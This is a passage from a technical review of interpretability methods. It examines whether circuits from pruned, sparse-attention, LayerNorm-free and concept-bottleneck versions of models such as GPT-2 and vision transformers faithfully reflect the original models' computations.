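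The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96 of them. Random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one on every prompt. As the researchers found more such circuits, up to 20, the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking.

Chen and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt their conclusion that many mechanisms for the task coexist in GPT-2's normal operation. Removing the first circuit reduced accuracy to 46%, about the level of guessing, although 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. Either the 96 shared connections are essential or the second circuit works only when other connections are removed too. In the second case, the mask has created a mechanism that does not operate alongside the first in the full model. The search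 was also trained to choose circuits whose removal ruins performance, so the 46% is not independent evidence that GPT-2 depends on the first circuit.

Training a mask to match the full model's outputs, including its mistakes, would make the search less likely to produce a better method than the model's. But *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) found that even circuits trained this way can score well on a task and still reproduce the model's errors poorly. Average scores can hide this mismatch. If a model and a circuit each get 10 of 100 prompts wrong, with no failures in common, both have 90% accuracy but they disagree on 20 prompts.

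### Pruning a vision transformer

Pruning can also produce an altered model for general use. Engineers delete most of a trained network's weights and train the rest a little further to recover the lost accuracy. If the result were easier to understand, pruning would be a less compute-intensive alternative to training a sparse model from scratch.

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested this on two vision transformers that sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and process them as tokens. The main pruning method, Wanda, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input and deletes the weights with the smallest products. Zhang then trained the pruned models for two more passes through the data, either on the correct labels or on the original model's outputs (distillation).

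Zhang also included a fine-tuned control, which received the same training on labels but kept all its weights. For DeiT-III, the main model, accuracy fell from 83.7% to 81.6% in the control and to 80.4% in the model with 70% of its weights deleted, so most of the loss occurred with the extra training alone. The table compares each model with the original. The neuron score measures how well the most important neurons in the last layer separate their class from others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

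| Model | Same top answer as original | KL divergence from original | Neuron score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 0 | 0.853 |
| Fine-tuned control | 90.0% | 0.75 | 0.773 |
| 70% deleted, trained on labels | 87.8% | 0.72 | 0.791 |
| 70% deleted, distilled | 90.7% | 0.15 | 0.818 |
| 90% deleted, trained on labels | 65.1% | 1.46 | 0.774 |

The extra training explains why the pruned model's neurons are less specific to a class than the original's. Their score fell from 0.853 to 0.791, but the score of the control, which had the extra training without the pruning, fell further. The control's KL divergence from the original is also as large as that of the model with 70% deleted, mostly because training on labels made both more confident.

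A separate control is less necessary with distillation. The original model already matches its own outputs perfectly, so distilling it into itself would hardly change it. Distillation is therefore the better choice for keeping the altered model close to the original.

Pruning made the weights more modular, meaning that they divided more cleanly into groups with strong connections within them and weak ones between them. Zhang measured how much of the connection strength ran between groups and compared it with copies of the network whose weights were shuffled. The gap was 0.27 in both the original and the control, 0.54 with 70% of the weights deleted, and 1.03 with 90% deleted. Most of the increase at 70% came from which weights were missing, because the gap was only 0.33 when the shuffled copies had the same weights missing.

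### Comparing circuits at matched fidelity

More modular weights could mean simpler decisions, so Zhang used learned masks to find a circuit for each of 100 classes. Each circuit must reproduce the model's decision about whether an image belongs to that class. Three changes to the method address weaknesses like those Drori found.

The target for pruning is the model's own decision, not the correct label. Zhang showed why this matters by training masks to give images of one class the score for an unrelated class. The masks kept 19% of the original model's units and were 92.9% accurate on new images, although the original model follows no such rule. Masks trained on random labels stayed near chance, so the result was not just memorisation.

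Second, Zhang limits LayerNorm's amplification. Freezing the scale exactly was unstable because setting units to their averages sometimes made activations so large that the calculation overflowed. Zhang's LayerNorm clamp instead divides by whichever is larger, the scale in the full model or the scale in the pruned one. This stops a circuit from amplifying weak signals but still lets LayerNorm shrink large ones.

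Third, Zhang compares circuits at matched fidelity, meaning that they reproduce their models' decisions equally well. Otherwise a circuit could look simpler just because it is less accurate. The measure is Cohen's κ:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a model assigns 10% of images to a class and a circuit assigns none, they agree on 90% of images. They would also agree on 90% by chance, so κ is zero. For each class, Zhang finds the lowest κ among the models' circuits and trims the other circuits to the smallest size that still reaches that κ.

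The original model's circuits contained 15.0% of its units on average, and the pruned models' circuits contained slightly more, at 15.6% to 15.9%. In a separate comparison with the control, fine-tuning alone increased circuit size by 0.24 percentage points, and deleting 70% of the weights increased it by another 0.58. These differences are small, but they provide no evidence that pruning made decisions simpler.

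The pruned models' circuits had three to nine times fewer weights than the original's, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the network. The circuits' share of the remaining weights rose slightly, from 22.8% to between 24% and 25% in the models trained on labels.

The result also depends on how the masks are trained and tested. In a comparison of 20 classes without the LayerNorm clamp, the pruned models' circuits appeared smaller than the original's, but the difference was within the margin of error. In one model with 90% deleted, the circuits were 6.1 points larger than the original's when all the images of the class were shown before any others, and 1.5 points larger when the order was shuffled.

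Pruned models are also more fragile, which could make their circuits look larger. When Zhang set a random 10% of units to their average activations, the original model kept 76% of its accuracy, but the models pruned by 70% kept about half of theirs. When Zhang replaced deleted units' activations with those from other images, the circuits of the distilled model pruned by 70% were still about 1.1 points larger than the original's, but the difference disappeared for the distilled model pruned by 90%.

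Equal circuit sizes can rule out a large gain in simplicity from pruning, but they don't show that the pruned and original models compute in the same way. Zhang did not compare which units the circuits contain, because two searches of the same model gave sets of units that only partly overlapped.

### Restoring deleted weights

Zhang also tested whether the circuits contain what the original model depends on. Zhang first deleted 70% of the original's weights without further training, which harmed some classes much more than others. Then, for one class at a time, Zhang restored deleted weights that connect two units in that class's circuit, which the search had found before the deletion. For comparison, Zhang restored the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or between random units.

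When Zhang pruned the network with Wanda, restoring weights from a class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage, measured by the fall in the log-probability of the right class. When Zhang deleted the smallest weights instead, restoring weights from the circuit undid 81%. Restoring the comparison sets undid at most 42%. Accuracy on the worst-affected class, American alligator, fell from 92% to 48% and returned to 92% when its own circuit's weights were restored.

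The circuits might contain weights that are important for every class. In a stricter comparison, Zhang restored equal numbers of weights inside and outside the circuit, matched by layer and Wanda importance score. Restoring the weights inside the circuit undid 94% of the damage, while restoring those outside undid 8%. In another comparison with Wanda, restoring the circuit's weights undid 95% of the damage, while restoring weights chosen by the best of five class-specific methods for ranking individual weights undid 65%.

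Passing the restoration test is better evidence than low task loss because it requires the circuit to predict the results of changes it was not trained on. The test changes individual weights in a damaged model, whereas the search for the circuit only replaced whole units with their averages in an otherwise intact one. However, a circuit with 15% of the units still contains about 11,000 of them, and the test doesn't show what steps they carry out. Zhang also applied it only to circuits from the original model, so it doesn't show how the retrained models work.

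### Smaller circuits from sparse factors

Zhang contrasts these results with those of Yan and colleagues, who found smaller circuits after rewriting a language model's weight matrices as products of two sparse matrices. Zhang suggests that pruning keeps units that acquired their roles during dense training, whereas factoring creates new units. This explanation would also fit Gao and colleagues' results, since training with sparse weights lets a model organise its computation around them. Testing the explanation would require training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start.

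Yan and colleagues tested whether creating new units was enough to explain the reduction in connections. They also factored one of GPT-2's matrices into dense matrices, which reproduced it exactly. Circuits built from the dense matrices needed more connections than the sparse ones for the same performance, so the new units were not the whole explanation. But each unit in the sparse version has fewer connections to begin with, so some of the reduction may be like the lower weight counts in Zhang's pruned models, which did not reflect simpler decisions.

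Zhang compares altered models with the original, while Yan and colleagues mainly compare their circuits with those from transcoders and other replacements. Yan and colleagues found that their circuits used fewer units and fewer connections, which makes sparse factors a more compact description than a transcoder. This does not show that sparse factors are simpler than the original model's own units.

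Yan and colleagues score each circuit against the altered model it came from. Suppose the original model favours the right answer by 4 points, the altered model favours it by 2, and so does the circuit. The circuit then scores 100%, although it reproduces only half of the original's preference. They usually compare circuits only when the altered models have nearly equal loss on ordinary text. This reduces the chance that a method wins by using a worse altered model, but the models could still differ on the task itself.

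A fine-tuned control would help most in the experiment on the whole of GPT-2 small. Training the altered model's nonzero values on 16.4 million tokens lowered its loss from 3.90 to 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a sparse model trained from scratch. Giving the original GPT-2 the same extra training would show how much of the improvement came from repairing the altered model and how much from adapting to the new text.

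## Retraining a model for sparse attention or without LayerNorm

Pruning deletes parts of a network and then retrains it to repair the damage. Two other edits keep the weight matrices but retrain the network to change how they work together. One trains a language model until each attention head reads from only a few tokens, and the other removes LayerNorm from GPT-2. Both barely change the average loss, but each changes the model's internals in a different way.

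### A gate on every attention edge

An attention head usually links each token to every earlier token with at least a little weight. Each link is called an attention edge. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) retrained two language models so that nearly all these edges carry no information.

Penalising the ordinary attention weights would not achieve this, because the function that produces them (softmax) never outputs exactly zero. Draye and colleagues therefore give each edge a gate that is either open (1) or closed (0). For token i reading from token j, the gate opens with probability

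P(open) = sigmoid(qᵢ · kⱼ)

The query qᵢ and the key kⱼ are vectors that the head already computes to decide where to attend. Sigmoid turns any number into a probability, so a product of 3 opens the gate 95% of the time and a product of −3 opens it 5% of the time. The head's output is

Σⱼ gateᵢⱼ · wᵢⱼ · vⱼ

Here w is the ordinary attention weight and v is what the head extracts from token j. The gates need no new parameters, so the original model's weights fit the new design unchanged. Closing a gate doesn't alter the remaining attention weights, so a head can output nothing. An ordinary head cannot easily do this because its attention weights always add up to 1.

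Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the loss at or below a target τ. It does this by minimising

expected open gates + λ · (loss − τ)

and adjusting λ along the way. When the loss is above the target, λ rises and accuracy matters more. When the loss is below it, λ falls and training closes more gates. Draye and colleagues also penalise the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, which makes training more stable.

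| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Edges left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets, and OLMo kept most of its performance on standard benchmarks. GPT-2 was trained on 64-token texts, where 0.22% of the edges is fewer than ten per head.

Sparse attention probably raises GPT-2's loss by more than 0.02, because that figure compares the sparse model with the original GPT-2 rather than with a fine-tuned control. In the LayerNorm experiments described below, which used the same dataset, about 500 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning lowered GPT-2's loss by roughly 0.1. The sparse model trained on at least about 20 billion tokens, so the extra training probably offset some of the increase in loss from closing the gates.

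### Smaller circuits in the sparse models

Draye and colleagues looked for circuits using pairs of prompts, one normal and one altered so that the model gives a wrong answer. They ranked each head by how much the model's preference for the right answer fell when they replaced the head's activation with the one from the altered prompt. They counted how many of the top heads they had to keep to preserve 90% of that preference. On a prompt that repeats a string of letters, they had to keep 9 heads in the sparse GPT-2 and 61 of the 144 in the original.

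On the other tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. The drop in edges is partly automatic, because the sparse GPT-2 has about 450 times fewer open edges than the original and the sparse OLMo about 230 times fewer. The circuits' edge counts shrank by a smaller factor than the models' did. The drop in heads is better evidence of a simpler organisation, because retraining did not remove any heads.

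Sparse attention also helps with a weakness of circuit tracing, which holds attention patterns fixed and so doesn't explain why a head attended where it did. Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and examined which heads carry the effect of one feature on another. Accounting for 90% of an effect took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer token pairs in the sparse model.

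For the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is', five heads in the retrained model carried 80% of the effect of the "large" features on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. All five read from the word "large" and wrote to the last token. Their attention to "large" came mainly from features for "opposite" and "large" on one side of the attention calculation and features for quoted words on the other. This account is fuller than most attribution graphs give, but it describes a transcoder's version of a retrained model, so applying it to the original GPT-2 means relying on two substitutions.

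### How much of the original survived

Draye and colleagues also compared the sparse GPT-2 with the original. They picked the most important heads in each model for the indirect object task and for a task about choosing a later year, and found that the two models' sets of heads overlapped by about 40% to 50%.

To compare single edges, they used 300 ordinary texts. They counted the open edges in each sparse head and took the same number of the strongest edges from the corresponding head in the original model. The two sets overlapped by about 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads.

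Low overlap is more informative here than in Sheng and Fu's comparison of dense and sparse models, because the sparse GPT-2 started from the original's weights. If retraining had only removed unimportant edges, most surviving edges should have been among the strongest in the original.

Both figures are hard to interpret, though, because the overlap expected by chance depends on how many heads are in each set. Two random sets of 20 heads out of 144 would share about 14% of their members, while two sets of 61 would share about 42%. Draye and colleagues don't report the size of the sets or a chance level for heads, so an overlap of 40% to 50% could be well above chance or close to it.

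The figure for edges may overstate how much the models differ. Heads in the original GPT-2 give much of their attention to the first token, often when they are otherwise inactive, so many of the strongest edges lead there. The second half of the sparse model has almost no such edges, probably because an inactive head can now close its gates instead. Leaving out the first token would show whether the other edges match better.

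A fine-tuned control would help too. Training on 20 billion tokens might change which heads matter most even with every gate open.

### A backbone or a new organisation

Draye and colleagues do not see the low overlap as a failure. They say the aim is to reorganise the computation into simpler pathways, and that the sparse model is more than a pruned version of the original. But they also describe sparse attention as a tool for "surfacing the minimal functional backbone underlying model behaviour", which suggests the backbone existed before the retraining. That description may fit the sparse model's own behaviour, but the overlap figures give little reason to believe it fits GPT-2's.

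Their conclusion that much of attention's computation is redundant has a similar weakness. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also says the result suggests that many attention patterns may be redundant noise. The experiment shows that a model can learn to do without most of its edges, but not that the original model didn't use them. Draye and colleagues note that keeping only the strongest few edges for each token breaks a trained model unless it is retrained, so the original seems to rely on many weaker edges that the retrained model can do without.

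### Removing LayerNorm one layer at a time

LayerNorm subtracts the mean μ of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, and applies a learned scale γ and offset β:

LN(x) = γ · (x − μ) / σ + β

LayerNorm's only nonlinear step is dividing by σ, the standard deviation of its input, and engineers can merge the other steps into the neighbouring weight matrices. In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, Heimersheim (2024) replaced σ with a constant, its average over a sample of text. Doing this in every layer at once broke the model, even though σ is similar for most tokens, and further training could not repair it.

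He therefore froze the scale gradually. He started with the LayerNorms before the MLP layers, then moved to those that feed the queries and keys in attention, then those that feed the vectors that heads copy, and finally the one before the output. The loss jumped at many of these steps and came back down with more training. The first token of a text and the end-of-text tokens have a much larger σ, so he gave them their own constant until late in the process. The procedure took about two hours on one GPU.

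Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. Larger models were less stable, so they kept updating the average σ until each LayerNorm was frozen and added a penalty for differences in σ between tokens. Both studies included a fine-tuned control with LayerNorm left in place. The table shows the losses on OpenWebText, the dataset they used for fine-tuning:

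| Model | Original | Fine-tuned control | Without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (Heimersheim, 1,000 steps) | 3.095 | 2.989 | 3.014 |
| GPT-2 small (Baroni and colleagues, 300 steps) | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 |

Removing LayerNorm raises GPT-2's loss by 0.01 to 0.07, but the extra training lowers it by more than that. Without the controls, removing LayerNorm could therefore appear to improve the model. Baroni and colleagues found that longer training did not close the gap with the control.

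Average loss on text similar to the fine-tuning data can also hide rare failures. On the Pile, a more varied collection of text, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original. The medians were close, at 1.09 and 1.01. Three texts out of 10,000 caused the difference. They contained characters such as tabs and form feeds that were missing from the fine-tuning data, and the loss on some tokens was in the millions.

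A model retrained without LayerNorm matches the original closely on most text but fails completely on a few off-distribution inputs. This is probably because LayerNorm rescales the final vector to a standard size, which limits how confident the original can be, and the retrained model has no such limit.

### Why direct effects become exact

A component's direct effect is how much its own contribution to the final vector changes the next-token scores. Researchers can measure it by subtracting that contribution and applying LayerNorm again. They often use a shortcut called direct logit attribution, which keeps σ at its old value so that they can calculate each component's share separately.

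Suppose LayerNorm divides the final vector, (3, 4), by its length, 5, and a word's score is the first entry of the result, 0.6. One component contributed (0, 4). If we remove this component but still divide by 5, the score stays at 0.6, so the component seems to have no effect. But the vector without it is (3, 0), whose length is 3, so the score would be 1, which means the component had lowered the score by 0.4.

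If the network always divides by 5, the shortcut is exact. Baroni and colleagues measured the shortcut's average error across the attention heads in three versions of GPT-2 small, as a percentage of the average effect. The error was 49% in the original, 58% in the control and 0% in the model without LayerNorm.

The 0% follows from the algebra whatever the weights are, so it isn't evidence that the altered model works like the original. The edit makes the shortcut exact by changing the network. In the example, fixing the scale changes the component's true effect from −0.4 to zero. Comparing each head's direct effect before and after the edit would better show whether the heads kept their roles.

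Removing LayerNorm did not improve a second shortcut, attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the results of activation patching (also called interchange intervention). Attribution patching is much faster but less accurate, and many researchers had blamed LayerNorm for its errors. Baroni and colleagues compared the two methods on 480 prompts for the indirect object task and scored the improvement in each layer, with positive scores meaning smaller errors without LayerNorm. The average was −0.026 with a standard deviation of 0.082, so there was no clear change. Other nonlinear steps, such as those in the attention and MLP layers, probably cause most of the errors.

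Attribution patching also gave very similar results across layers in the original model, the control and the model without LayerNorm. This is mild evidence that all three handle the task similarly. But Baroni and colleagues patched the whole residual stream between layers, so the results do not show which heads or neurons were responsible.

### Neurons that act through LayerNorm

Some neurons in GPT-2 depend on LayerNorm, the step that the edit removes. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied entropy neurons, also called confidence neurons, which are neurons in the last MLP layer that have large output weights but almost no direct effect on any token's score. They write in directions that the final weight matrix maps to nearly zero. Their output makes the final vector longer, so LayerNorm shrinks everything else in it.

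By lengthening the vector that LayerNorm rescales, a confidence neuron can lower the model's confidence without changing which token it ranks highest. If there are only two possible tokens and one scores 2 higher than the other, the higher-scoring token has a probability of 88%. If the neuron doubles the vector's length, LayerNorm halves the gap to 1 and that probability falls to 73%.

To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues set single neurons to their average activation, once letting LayerNorm's scale change in response and once holding it fixed. In GPT-2 small, fixing the scale removed much of the effect for six confidence neurons but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. They also found confidence neurons in several other models, including LLaMA2 7B.

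The neurons seem to hedge against confident mistakes. One of them slightly raises the loss when GPT-2 small predicts correctly, but prevents very large losses when the model assigns high probability to a wrong token. When a text repeats itself, the model assigns very high probability to its next-token prediction, and this neuron becomes more active. Holding the neuron's activation at its earlier average reduced the entropy of the predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, by up to 70%.

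Baroni and colleagues looked for the same neurons after removing LayerNorm. In GPT-2 medium, the three strongest confidence neurons were the same in the original, the control and the model without LayerNorm. They still had large output weights and still wrote in directions that have little effect on the final matrix's output. Setting all three to their average activation lowered the original model's entropy by more than 3% and changed its loss by only 0.1%, but it changed nothing in the model without LayerNorm. A researcher who identified confidence neurons by their weights alone would therefore still find them in that model, even though they no longer regulate confidence there.

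The confidence neurons also had less effect in the control than in the original model, so fine-tuning weakened them even with LayerNorm in place. The reason is unclear.

### Overconfidence has more than one cause

We would expect a model without its confidence neurons to be overconfident. After LayerNorm was removed from GPT-2 medium, the model's average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its probabilities matched its accuracy less well. But the missing neurons do not fully explain the difference between models with and without LayerNorm. When Baroni and colleagues disabled the top three confidence neurons in the control for GPT-2 small, its entropy fell to the level of the model without LayerNorm, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06.

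The pattern is also different in the largest model, GPT-2 XL. Its entropy was 2.396 originally, 2.358 after fine-tuning alone (the control) and 2.381 after fine-tuning and removing LayerNorm, so the control was the most confident of the three. Disabling the top three confidence neurons in the original model made it less confident, while disabling them had the opposite effect in the smaller models.

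Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) identify another possible cause in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*. With the final LayerNorm in place, doubling the length of the final vector does not change the prediction, so making it longer does not lower the loss. Without the LayerNorm, a longer vector lowers the loss whenever the right token is already ahead. In the earlier example, doubling the gap from 2 to 4 raises the probability from 88% to 98%. The penalty that Baroni and colleagues used discourages differences between tokens, but all the vectors could still grow together.

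Kanavalau and colleagues therefore keep the final LayerNorm by default and remove only the ones inside the network. In small models trained on simple stories, this raised the loss by about 0.7% to 1.5%. Removing the final one as well, with a penalty that holds the vectors at a fixed size, raised it by 0.8% to 1.8%. Keeping the final LayerNorm also helps someone who wants to explain the original model, because it preserves the step that confidence neurons act through. However, direct effects on the output are then no longer exact.

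### Required changes and side effects

Making attention sparse necessarily removes most edges, along with any computation that spreads information over many weak ones. It may also have changed which heads matter for a task, though sparsity doesn't require that. Removing LayerNorm necessarily disables anything that works by changing a vector's scale, including the confidence neurons.

Removing LayerNorm also changed how the model treats the first token. In GPT-2 medium with LayerNorm, the length of the first token's vector grows from about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer, while other tokens' vectors stay much shorter. Without LayerNorm, its length stays between about 300 and 500. The control kept the long vector, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the change. The model probably had to adapt because nothing now shrinks an unusually long vector before it enters the next layer. The share of heads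 that give the first token at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55% to 45%, so much of the original behaviour persisted through some other mechanism.

The two edits raised GPT-2 small's reported loss by almost the same amount, 0.02 and 0.025, but there is reason to expect that sparse attention changed the model's internal workings more. Its training rewards any reorganisation that closes another gate, and it ran for at least 20 billion tokens. LayerNorm removal used between about 160 and 500 million tokens on GPT-2 small, and mainly rewarded the model for predicting text well again. But no one has measured both altered models in the same way. The overlap of important heads has been reported only for sparse attention, and the internal comparisons include fine-tuned controls only for LayerNorm removal.

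Claims about LayerNorm's role have also become narrower. The 2025 version of Baroni and colleagues' paper concludes that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The ICLR 2026 version, *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, says only that these models do not need it to maintain comparable performance. The narrower claim fits the evidence better, since the original GPT-2 does use LayerNorm to regulate its confidence.

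Heimersheim mainly wanted a capable language model that is easier to study, and says it is unknown whether findings about it would transfer to the original. Baroni and colleagues think researchers can study their models in place of the originals if they are cautious. That is reasonable for forming hypotheses about what a particular attention head does, but it would be a mistake to use these models to study how GPT-2 expresses uncertainty.

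## Bottlenecks inserted into a trained model

Engineers can insert a new, restrictive layer into a trained model and make the model's predictions depend on it. In a concept bottleneck, each unit in the layer stands for a concept that people named in advance. With a codebook or an inserted sparse autoencoder (SAE), the units are learned during training and researchers label them afterwards. These layers can make a model easier to read and control, but there is little evidence that the original model relied on the same units.

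### A layer of named concepts

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a classifier into two parts. The first part, g, turns an input x into a list of concept scores, such as one for wing colour and one for beak shape. The second part, f, receives only those scores and predicts the label y, such as the bird's species. Joint training minimises

task loss(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σⱼ concept loss(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

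Here cⱼ is the true value of concept j, taken from human annotations, and λ sets the weight on concept accuracy relative to label accuracy. Koh and colleagues also trained the two parts separately, training f either on the true concepts or on the predictions of an already trained g.

They tested this on photographs of 200 bird species with annotations for 112 attributes. The jointly trained model misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for a standard model that ignored the attributes. Training the parts separately raised the error to about 24%. But the joint model was slightly more accurate than the standard one at grading arthritis in knee x-rays.

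A model built this way has no original that needs explaining. A trained classifier that someone refits with a bottleneck does.

### Refitting a trained classifier

In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) freeze the trained network and replace only its final decision step. For each concept, they collect 50 images that show it and 50 that do not. They find the flat boundary that best separates the two groups' activations and use the direction perpendicular to it as the concept's vector, c. If h is the network's last hidden vector for an image, the concept's score is (h · c) / ‖c‖². A sparse linear classifier predicts the label from these scores.

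The table shows the accuracy of the original and of two refitted versions, one of which has a side channel that bypasses the concepts:

| Dataset | Original | Concepts only | Concepts and side channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.8% | 77.7% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% |
| Birds | 61.2% | 58.8% | 61.0% |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained the new decision step on the correct labels rather than on the original model's answers, so similar accuracy does not even show that the two models give the same answers to the same inputs.

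### Scores that carry more than their names

A concept score leaks when it carries information about the label that the concept's true value does not. Suppose a classifier has to distinguish four equally common species, and "black wings" is its only concept:

| Species | Black wings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Raven | Yes | 0.95 |
| Crow | Yes | 0.80 |
| Gull | No | 0.20 |
| Dove | No | 0.05 |

If we round the scores to yes or no, they are all correct, so the classifier's concept accuracy is perfect. The concept's true value only narrows the choice to two species, which allows 50% accuracy. But the exact scores identify all four species, so f can reach 100%, and black wings do not explain why the classifier chose a raven over a crow.

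Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. If a user raises a crow's score for black wings from 0.80 to 1, because the wings are certainly black, the classifier's answer changes to raven. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that correcting the concepts can make a leaking model less accurate.

Joint training encourages leakage. Lowering the crow's score from 0.95 to 0.80 adds a little to the concept loss but greatly reduces the task loss. Koh and colleagues gave the concept loss a weight (λ) of only 0.01 for the birds, so part of the joint model's advantage over the separately trained ones may come from leakage.

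*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) measures the leakage of a single concept as

max(0, (I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y))

I(ĉ; y) is the information the predicted score carries about the label, I(c; y) is the information the concept's true value carries about the label, and H(y) is the uncertainty about the label when neither is known. In the example, these are 2 bits, 1 bit and 2 bits, so the leakage is 0.5.

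*Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured this kind of leakage in four designs, averaged over concepts, with one training run each. A standard concept bottleneck scored 0.052, and a design that represents each concept as a probability distribution scored 0.108. A design that predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts scored lowest, at 0.002. Its concept scores don't need to carry extra information, because that information can reach the output without them. Low leakage alone therefore doesn't show that the concepts account for a decision.

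*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test that gives each image the concept labels of another image, chosen at random, and then retrains the model. These labels contain no information about the images, so a model that depends on the concepts' meaning should do no better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10.

This test would be useful for post-hoc bottlenecks. Concept vectors fitted to shuffled labels would point in largely arbitrary directions, but 170 such directions could still capture much of what h contains. Yuksekgonul and colleagues raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 52% to 60% by replacing their 170 concepts with 527 derived from text descriptions. Some of that gain could come from having more directions, regardless of which concepts they represent.

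Rounding every score to 0 or 1 before it reaches f prevents the leakage in the bird example but lowers accuracy to 50%. To recover the accuracy, engineers often give the classifier a second source of information.

### A path around the concepts

Yuksekgonul and colleagues add a second linear classifier, r, which reads the whole hidden vector:

output = f(concept scores) + r(h)

"Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models" fits the concept part first, holds it fixed, and then trains a side channel, r, to make up for what is missing. The side channel recovers most of the lost accuracy. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy from 52% to 68%, so it must have changed the answer given by the named concepts alone for at least 16% of the images.

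Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that the side channel changes a prediction only when the concept part is wrong, and does not alter the concept part's confident predictions. They acknowledge that the side channel may dominate when the concepts are insufficient.

Even when the answer stays the same, the side channel can make the concept weights misleading. Suppose h has two entries, u and v, and the original's score for "crow" is 2u + 3v. The concept score for black wings is u. If u and v are nearly equal on most images, the concept part will learn a weight of about 5, because u can stand in for v. The side channel can then learn −3u + 3v:

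5u + (−3u + 3v) = 2u + 3v

The refitted model matches the original on every possible input, but it gives black wings a weight of 5, while the original gives u a weight of 2. The match would still hold with a concept weight of 0 or 100, since the side channel could make up the difference. When all the parts are linear, as they are here, matching the original's outputs is no evidence that the concept weights are right.

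*Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) tested whether adding a side channel to a post-hoc bottleneck changes how it responds to corrected concepts. The test used cases where correcting the concepts had worked poorly. The side channel slightly improved predictions but did not significantly change the effect of corrections.

### Concept bottlenecks in language models

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) similarly added a bottleneck layer to pretrained language models. To classify restaurant reviews and other texts, they asked ChatGPT for concepts typical of each class, such as "overpriced" for negative reviews. A separate model scored how well each training text matched each concept. They then trained the language model and the new layer to reproduce these scores, so the original model's weights changed too.

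Before training, Sun and colleagues set a text's score to zero for every concept that belonged to another class. On Yelp reviews, this raised accuracy from 93.1% to 98.1%, slightly above the 97.8% of a conventionally fine-tuned model. However, it makes the concept labels depend on the text's correct class. A positive review that complains about prices gets a zero for "overpriced", so the unit for that concept learns something closer to "overpriced, in a negative review". Comparing the model's scores with these labels would not reveal the problem, because the labels contain the same class information.

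Sun and colleagues assess faithfulness by having people rate how well the units' names fit the texts that activate them most. The average rating was 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for an earlier approach. These ratings measure readability, so a better test of the refitted model was to remove the "overpriced" unit, which changed the classification of 2,726 test reviews from negative to positive. Another language model classified 79% of these reviews as describing something overpriced. The refitted classifier therefore seems to use the unit roughly as its name suggests, but a conventionally fine-tuned classifier may work differently.

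A few named concepts are not enough to predict the next word, so for text generation Sun and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B a side channel of unnamed units. They also trained a linear classifier to detect the concepts in the unnamed units, and trained those units to make the classifier fail. The table shows results for encyclopedia topics with and without this extra training. Steering succeeds if switching on a topic's named unit makes the model write about that topic.

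| Training | Named units identify the topic | Steering succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the opposing classifier | 99.3% | 21% |
| With the opposing classifier | 99.2% | 76% |

A named unit can therefore detect its concept almost perfectly but still have little effect on the model's output. The extra training helps, but a linear classifier can miss information that the side channel stores nonlinearly.

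Some newer models include concepts in their basic design. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a language model trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. The company's *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* describes the model's internal vectors as sums of about 33,000 concepts that people specified, about 100,000 that the model learned for itself, and a remainder that these concepts do not account for.

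### Codebooks inside the network

*Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) inserts bottlenecks throughout a transformer, with units that are learned during training. Each bottleneck has a codebook, typically a list of 10,000 vectors called codes. The bottleneck compares the incoming activation vector with every code and passes on only the sum of the k most similar ones. With k = 8, it can transmit at most 91 bits, compared with 16,384 for a vector of 1,024 ordinary 16-bit numbers.

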